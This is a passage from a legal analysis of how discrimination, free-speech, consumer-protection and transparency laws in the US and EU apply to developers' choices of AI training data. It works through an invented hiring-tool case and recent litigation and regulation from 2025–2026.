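A training set is also a compilation of other people's words. Inserra (2026), in *xAI Sues Over Yet Another Colorado Law That Threatens Free Expression*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that developers make expressive decisions when they choose data and weight different information, and calls these decisions "functionally identical" to those of a newspaper's editorial board. R Street Institute's *The Problem With Telling AI What to Think* adds that competing models answer the same questions differently because their developers hold different values. It also argues that under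 Colorado's law, users would receive only answers that the state had in effect approved.

Both organizations object most strongly to an exemption in Colorado's 2024 law for systems that "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". They argue that the law discriminates by viewpoint because it punished one kind of unequal effect and permitted another. That is a serious objection to the Colorado law, but it doesn't apply to Title VII, which has no such exemption.

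Inserra also accepts that Colorado may enforce existing laws against people who use AI illegally. xAI goes further and names the Civil Rights Act, the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as less restrictive ways to fight discrimination. Applicants suing under those statutes could cite this against the company, but with limited effect, because xAI describes the statutes as bans on intentional discrimination and criticizes Colorado for also covering statistical imbalances.

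One weakness in the comparison with parades and feeds is that audiences see those compilations, while nobody outside the company reads the training data. The developer uses the data to set billions of numbers in the model, which then writes something new. Data choices can still affect what the model says, as the ablations showed.

*Moody* is also narrower than its supporters suggest. The Court returned both cases to the lower courts because they had not examined each function that the laws covered, and it noted that direct messages or a payment service might raise different issues from a news feed. It left open the status of feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, wondered whether a platform makes an expressive choice if it lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Some developers delegate similarly. The developers of the Portuguese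 models, for example, left judgments of toxicity to another company's model.

### When a discrimination law burdens speech

Title VII can forbid an employer from rejecting an applicant even though the rejection letter consists of words. In *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), the Supreme Court gave the example of an employer's "White Applicants Only" sign. A ban on racial discrimination in hiring requires the employer to take the sign down, but it still regulates conduct.

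*Pittsburgh Press Co. v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973) is closer to a dispute over ranking because it concerned how a newspaper arranged information. The newspaper printed job advertisements in separate columns for men and women, and argued that the layout was an editorial judgment. The Court upheld an order against it, 5–4, because the columns helped employers discriminate illegally.

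Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a general law aimed at conduct may incidentally burden expression if it serves an important government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and burdens speech no more than that interest requires. This test is much easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny, which applies to laws that target speech for its content.

A law can violate the First Amendment even if the state calls it a regulation of conduct. In *Hurley*, the Court objected to using an ordinary discrimination law to change a parade's message. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), it held that Colorado could not use its discrimination law to make a designer create wedding websites carrying messages the designer disagreed with. In *Chiles* (2026), which Inserra also cites, it treated a licensed counselor's conversations as speech, although the state was regulating a profession. A court would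 therefore have to ask whether the plaintiff in a case about training data seeks to change a message or a decision about a person. The ACLU (2026) notes that some uses of AI models are protected speech or editorial activity and others are not.

The free-speech defence is strongest where plaintiffs have no disparate-impact claim, as with a chatbot's essay on affirmative action, which disparate-impact law doesn't regulate. The essay communicates ideas on a public issue, and the user who requested it has a constitutional interest in receiving it. A law that punished the developer for the essay's viewpoint would almost certainly fail.

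A developer's best precedent for defending a ranked list of applicants as speech is *Zhang v. Baidu.com* (2014), in which a federal trial court held that the First Amendment barred pro-democracy writers from suing a search company for leaving their work out of its results. But a ranked list of applicants differs from search results because an employer uses it to decide whom to interview, while a search engine suggests what the public might read. The test scores in *Griggs* also conveyed information about applicants, but the Court judged the tests as hiring requirements.

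xAI's own contracts distinguish between these uses. Its consumer terms forbid using the chatbot for high-stakes automated decisions about employment, credit or housing, while its terms for business customers contain no such express ban. xAI also says that human resources staff can use Grok to screen résumés. A company that separates conversation from decisions in its contracts can't easily argue that a court must treat them alike.

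The hard case is a base model that supports both a chatbot and business products, as xAI's Grok does. If liability for unequal rankings led xAI to change the underlying data, the chatbot's essays might change as well, which would give xAI a real grievance. How serious it is depends on the remedy. A court order telling a developer which texts to add, and how much weight to give them, would resemble the order in *Hurley* to admit a group of marchers. Damages for an unlawful hiring product would let the developer choose how to respond. It could, for instance, correct the hiring version in post-training or stop offering the model for screening, without changing the chatbot. Courts that want to avoid the constitutional problem have good reason to prefer narrower remedies such as damages.

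The developer also has to be consistent about why it chose the filter. Describing the word list as an expression of its values helps its speech defence but makes business necessity harder to prove, while describing the list as routine cleanup does the opposite. In the invented case, the company never noticed that its filter removed a dialect, so the removal was hardly part of any message it meant to send.

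Even if a court applied strict scrutiny, the developer might lose. The Supreme Court has treated ending discrimination as a compelling interest, as in *Roberts v. United States Jaycees* (1984), which required a private club to admit women as full members. But it has not settled whether preventing unintended effects is equally compelling, and a court that shared the Office of Legal Counsel's view of disparate impact would probably decide that it is not.

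### Correction as deception

The second objection began with President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025. The order says that state laws increasingly require companies to "embed ideological bias within models". It singles out Colorado's law, which it says may force models to "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the FTC to explain how Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, preempts (overrides) state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

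The FTC responded on July 1, 2026, with a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the reasoning, which has four main steps:

1. AI companies have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to give accurate answers that serve the customer's purpose.
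2. Customers reasonably expect this.
3. A company that steers its system toward a different, undisclosed goal may therefore mislead them.
4. Trying to comply with a state law does not excuse the deception.

The FTC's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. The theory does not cover ordinary mistakes. Inventing a court case because the technology is imperfect does not by itself violate Section 5, but a company may not misrepresent how often this happens.

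A company can avoid the problem by telling customers what its model is designed to do. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the disclosure must be prominent enough to change what customers expect, so a line in the terms of service would not suffice. Arnold & Porter notes that the proposal leaves unclear whether a developer could simply say it designs its outputs to comply with discrimination law.

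The deception theory is sound in some circumstances. An employer that buys a ranking tool would want to know if the vendor had tuned it to favor certain applicants, and the employer could itself face a claim for the result. Most of the recent models in the audit by Gao and colleagues slightly favored Black or female names. A vendor that deliberately trained for that preference while advertising a neutral tool would be exposed to a deception claim under any ordinary reading of Section 5.

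But customers may also expect a vendor to correct for unlawful discrimination. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that a reasonable consumer assumes companies obey the law, and cites a poll in which 75% of respondents favored making companies show that the AI they use in hiring, lending and housing does not discriminate. The poll, by a civil rights coalition, measured support for a rule, not beliefs about existing products. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), writing with 20 other attorneys general, makes the stronger argument that a tool that screened out qualified older applicants could be deceptive if the vendor had sold it as a lawful way to screen applicants.

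### What "accurate" means for selected data

Whether a correction suppresses accuracy depends on what the model is supposed to be accurate about. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, contrasts three uses of AI. A program that diagnoses disease can be checked against labeled examples with a correct answer. Judging job applications is more subjective. The three groups consider the idea of accuracy incoherent for a language model as a whole, because individual statements can be true or false but a question may have many good answers.

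They add that, in the strictest technical sense, a language model is accurate if it reproduces the statistical patterns of its training text. By that measure, a model trained on the filtered text could be perfectly accurate even if the word-list filter had removed much of one dialect. Removing the filter wouldn't produce a neutral standard either, because the developer had already chosen which parts of the web to collect.

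The most useful measure of a hiring tool's accuracy is how often it picks people who would do the job well. The first two rows of the table use the earlier example in which half of each group would be good workers, with the added assumption that restoring the dialect text lets the tool recognize good workers equally often in both groups. The last two rows use the other example, in which 60% of group A and 45% of group B would be good workers.

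| Tool | Group A passed | Group B passed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on filtered text | 200 of 400 (50%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 390 of 600 (65%) |
| Trained with dialect text restored | 200 of 400 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 420 of 600 (70%) |
| Perfect predictor | 240 of 400 (60%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 600 of 600 (100%) |
| Perfect predictor, adjusted to equal rates | 240 of 400 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 570 of 600 (95%) |

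In the first pair, the correction closes the gap and makes the tool more accurate, because the gap came from the tool's errors about group B. In the second pair, closing the gap means passing 30 people who would do the job badly. The FTC's concern fits only the second kind of correction, but the FTC does not distinguish the two in its examples. Beaudet reports that the Digital Chamber, a trade association, made the same complaint, objecting that facial recognition systems need extra training to work equally well on Black and white faces.

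Disparate-impact law doesn't require the second kind of correction either, because an alternative has to serve the employer about as well as the practice it would replace. A cautious developer might still overcorrect to avoid being sued, and the FTC has reason to worry if the developer hides it.

The FTC once treated inaccuracy and discrimination as parts of the same problem. In its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which EPIC cites, it found that facial recognition had harmed Black, Asian, Latino and women customers in particular, and it faulted the company for not testing whether the matches were accurate. The commission has since abandoned disparate-impact claims under Section 5.

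### Preemption and the opposition to the proposal

The FTC concedes that its statute does not expressly preempt state law and relies on implied preemption instead. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the agency's argument that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5.

A law against discrimination doesn't require secrecy. If disclosing a change to a model prevents deception, as the FTC says it can, a company can make the change to comply with state law and tell its customers. The FTC would then have to argue that the state law is an obstacle to the purposes of Section 5. Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC might argue that state liability could push developers toward changes that are difficult to disclose fully.

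EPIC and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office reply that the commission cannot preempt state law with a policy statement, and the attorneys general say that only Congress or the courts can decide the matter. The preemption theory would not affect a Title VII claim, because Title VII is a federal statute. It would pose a greater risk to the applicants in the invented case if they sued under California, Illinois or New Jersey law.

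Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation also object on free-speech grounds. They imagine an agency announcing that newspapers have promised readers the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editorial practices or print a disclaimer. They argue that nobody would accept this as consumer protection. The FTC would probably respond that it targets misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. This argument works for a specific advertisement, but it is less convincing if the supposed promise of neutrality is only implied and an official must decide which answers are ideological.

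The three groups rely on *Moody* and *Hurley*, as xAI does against Colorado. If choosing data is protected speech, the protection covers developers that want to reduce disparities as well as those that refuse. A developer would have trouble raising both objections in this section, because a strong version of the free-speech objection would defeat much of the FTC's proposal. Federal policy has a similar tension. The Justice Department has joined a company that says the government may not dictate a model's values, while the FTC proposes to police those values when developers do not disclose them.

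The proposal has some sympathy outside the government. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) describes the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue, because people now rely on them for financial, legal and medical information. The comment period closed on July 31. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final statement. A final statement would set out the commission's enforcement policy but would not bind the courts.

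### Neutrality as a condition of federal purchases

The federal government has also set requirements for the values of the AI models it buys. Executive Order 14319 of July 23, 2025, titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directs agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It lists critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism as concepts of concern. Like the FTC's proposal, the order allows for disclosure, since vendors can meet the neutrality requirement partly by sharing documents such as a model's system prompt.

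The government has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator. Even Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which oppose the FTC's proposal, say the purchasing order "may well be permissible". The R Street Institute draws the same distinction but worries that vague terms let governments use their buying power to influence how companies handle ideology. The Supreme Court set one limit in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), holding that the government could not require groups receiving federal money to adopt its view on prostitution. An agency could therefore specify how the model it buys should behave, but would have difficulty requiring the vendor to give its other customers the same model.

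A developer with one base model may find it cheaper to apply the government's standard to all its customers. Neutrality is also a value choice, because someone has to decide which sources are balanced and which are ideological. If that decision led the model to rank one group's job applications lower, the federal contract would help explain the developer's motive, but it would not show that the ranking predicts job performance. An executive order also cannot waive Title VII.

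## Laws that regulate training data directly

Disparate-impact law applies only after someone has lost a job, a home or a loan. A legislature can instead place duties on whoever prepares the data, as Colorado, California and the European Union have done in different ways. A regulator enforcing such a duty doesn't have to prove that a data filter caused a rejection, because the developer breaks the law by failing to examine or describe its data. But a developer can complete all the paperwork and still release a model that ranks one group lower.

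How much these laws would help the applicants in the hypothetical case depends on whether they apply to the company that first chose the data, whether they require anyone to measure the effects on groups, and whether the applicants could use the resulting records as evidence.

### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's 2024 AI act, Senate Bill 24-205, came closest to imposing a duty to prevent disparate impact. It required developers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. High-risk systems were those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions such as hiring or lending. Algorithmic discrimination included unlawful unequal effects as well as unequal treatment.

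The act presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if it met certain requirements. The developer had to summarise its training data for deployers, explain how it had examined its sources for bias, and describe how it had tested the system for discrimination. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* adds that developers had to report known discrimination risks to the attorney general and deployers within 90 days of discovering them. Deployers had to carry out their own impact assessments.

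Reasonable care is a negligence standard, so a developer's precautions could have satisfied it even though they would not excuse an unjustified disparity under Title VII. After Dodge and colleagues published the removal rates for the C4 word list in 2021, a developer that adopted the list could hardly have called the loss of dialect text unforeseeable, but it could have said that no experiment had linked the loss to hiring decisions. If it had trained a few pairs of small models, found no effect on rankings and recorded the result, it would probably have met its duty, even if the finished tool later disadvantaged the group.

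No court applied the standard, because Colorado postponed the act and then replaced it before it took effect.

### What Colorado's new act requires

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's suit against the state delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new act drops the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments, and it does not require anyone to test for unequal effects.

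Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a developer to give deployers a description of the tool's intended uses, its known limitations, and the categories of data used to train it, "to the extent known". The developer must also provide instructions for monitoring and human review, announce material updates, and keep records for three years. Listing the categories as "web pages, books and code" would probably be enough, and the bill does not require the developer to say what it filtered out.

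Within 30 days, the employer must explain to rejected applicants what part the tool played in the decision. If they ask, it must also identify the tool, its version, its developer and the sources of the personal data the tool used. Applicants can also correct errors and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision.

The act covers some companies further back in the supply chain, but only if they meant their product for such decisions. A company that makes a component is not a developer if someone builds it into a hiring tool without the company's actual knowledge. A chatbot that answers questions or generates content is exempt if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids using its output in them. An AI lab could therefore keep its chatbot outside the act largely through its contract terms.

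The act also requires courts hearing discrimination suits under existing state law to divide fault between developer and deployer according to how much each contributed to the violation. If a court awarded an applicant $100,000 and found the developer 30% at fault, the developer's share would be $30,000. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed or agreed to, and the tool materially influenced the decision.

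It is less clear whether this lets applicants sue a developer they could not have sued before. The act provides that a developer "may be held liable" for discrimination and refers to "liability under this section", which suggests that they can. But it states that it creates no new private right of action, and it ties liability to violations of existing law. The cautious reading is that the act divides fault among companies that state discrimination law already covers. If a court took the broader view, applicants in Colorado could much more easily show that the developer is a proper defendant.

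The act voids any term in a contract between a developer and a deployer that would protect either company from damages for its own part in discrimination, although both may buy insurance. This prevents a vendor from promising to cover an employer's share, which Chang expects vendors to do elsewhere. The ban might not cover a contract between a laboratory and a vendor that builds on its model, because its wording addresses contracts with deployers and contracts for using a tool in decisions.

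Only the attorney general can enforce the documentation and notice rules. Until 2030, companies generally have 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible, unless they violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year and assumed it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The department issued draft rules on October 6 and said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this promise is not binding and asks for at least 12 months to comply. EPIC and two other advocacy groups want stronger rules. The department has so few staff that it is unlikely to check whether many developers' descriptions of their data are complete.

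### California's public summaries

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. It applies to anyone who builds a system for public use in the state or substantially modifies one. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the 12 required topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, whether they contain personal information, and whether and why the developer cleaned or processed them.

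The company in the invented case could satisfy the last requirement by writing that it removed pages containing offensive words to make its model suitable for general use. It would not have to publish its word list or say how many pages it removed in each dialect. The requirement also concerns cleaning by the developer itself, so a company that started from a ready-made collection, as the *OPEN-1B* team did, might have nothing to report about filters that others had already run.

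xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2025, before the law took effect. It argues that the law forces it to speak, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which the government can regulate more easily than political speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not rule that the law is constitutional. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer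 where the state's power to demand such information ends. The court had not ruled by November 28, and developers must still publish summaries.

xAI's position here fits awkwardly with its argument in Colorado that choosing training data is expression. A newspaper can keep its editorial discussions private, so the two claims don't contradict each other. But the more xAI insists that nobody may see its data choices, the harder it is to argue that they convey a message to anyone.

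California says the summaries help people judge where a system's biases might come from. If the Ninth Circuit accepts that purpose, states could try to require more useful details, such as the share of text in each dialect that a filter removes. Developers would then have a stronger trade-secret objection, because those details would reveal how a particular filter works.

### The European Union's data rules

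The EU's AI Act regulates the quality of training data. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, which include tools that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) must examine its training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. The provider must also document the system's accuracy for specific groups, which could reveal that a hiring tool recognises good workers in group A far more often than in group B.

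Testing for bias may require information about people's ethnicity, religion or health, which European privacy law normally restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU AI Act in July, moved the exception for such testing into a new Article 4a. A provider may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must restrict access, record why the use was necessary, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to developers of other systems and models, but does not require them to test.

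The same regulation delayed the main duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Public summary for new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Public summary for general-purpose models released before that date | August 2, 2027 |
| Article 10 for hiring, credit and similar systems | December 2, 2027 (previously August 2, 2026) |
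| Article 10 for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

Hiring tools already on the market by December 2027 will not have to comply until their design changes significantly. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The vendor of a ranking tool may know little about the web pages behind the model it licenses. The Act therefore requires a written agreement in which the model's supplier promises the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. Publishers of open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A company that publishes such a model's weights for download could therefore have to help a European vendor comply, even though it is almost certainly not an employer's agent under American law. How much it must reveal about its original filters is unsettled.

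Developers of general-purpose models face separate rules. They must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content, using a template from the EU's AI Office. The template covers the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites. This information is more useful to copyright holders than to rejected applicants. Most developers must also keep technical documentation for regulators on how they curated the data and, where applicable, how they looked for bias. Companies that build on the model receive a shorter version that also covers curation. Among these regimes, only this one expressly requires the original developer to record its filtering methods, but the public does not see those records.

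### Indirect discrimination in Europe

Someone rejected because of a biased tool would sue under the EU's equality laws, not the AI Act. Under those laws, indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the defendant shows that the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company installed meters more than six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district to prevent tampering, while meters elsewhere were less than two metres up. The EU's Court of Justice accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim. It told the Bulgarian court to check whether less harmful measures would work as well, and whether the burden on residents was out of proportion to the aim.

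Reducing abuse would easily count as a legitimate aim for the word list, because the European test does not require a connection to a particular job. The list is also appropriate, because it does reduce abuse. Necessity would be harder to show, since a classifier that uses context might reduce abuse almost as well. At the third step of the American disparate-impact test, the plaintiff has to prove that such an alternative exists, whereas in Europe the defendant has to justify not using it. A European court can also reject a practice that has no good alternative if the practice does excessive harm.

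A defendant's secrecy can also help European plaintiffs. In *Danfoss* (1989), women at a Danish company earned less on average under a pay system they could not understand, and the Court of Justice required the employer to prove that the system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, or why, but that an employer's refusal to give any information could help establish a presumption of discrimination. National law largely determines whom an applicant can sue, so these rules help more against an employer than against the developer of its underlying model.

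### How the laws compare

| Law | Reaches the company that first chose the data | Requires measuring effects on groups | Records an injured person could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act (never in force) | Only if it developed a high-risk system | Largely, through bias testing and impact assessments | Mostly held by companies and the attorney general |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Only if it meant its product for such decisions | No | The tool's name, version and developer |
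| California's AB 2013 | Yes, if it offers a generative system to the public | No | A public summary, too general to prove causation |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Indirectly, through agreements with suppliers | Yes, from December 2027 | Detailed, but held by companies and authorities |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | No general duty | A public summary, with more detail for regulators |
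| EU indirect-discrimination law | Depends on national law | No, though statistics can support a claim | No general right, but secrecy can count against the defendant |

The laws that apply most directly to the original developer require the least measurement. None of them clearly requires developers even to measure how much harmless text each filter removes in different dialects, although developers could do this without knowing how employers will use the model.

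The records that EU law requires would be the most useful in court. Under the 2026 amendments, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a company's documentation through the authorities that supervise AI products, if they need it for their work. A rejected applicant cannot do this and would have to persuade an equality body to investigate. The European Commission proposed a directive that would have let injured people ask a court to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, but withdrew it in 2025.

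An applicant could combine the two state laws. Someone rejected in Colorado in 2027 could ask the employer which tool it used and who developed it. If the vendor had disclosed which model the tool was built on, the applicant could look up the summary California requires for that model and perhaps learn that its developer had removed offensive pages. That might make a complaint more specific, but the applicant would still need a court order to get the word list and an experiment to show that the list had lowered anyone's ranking.
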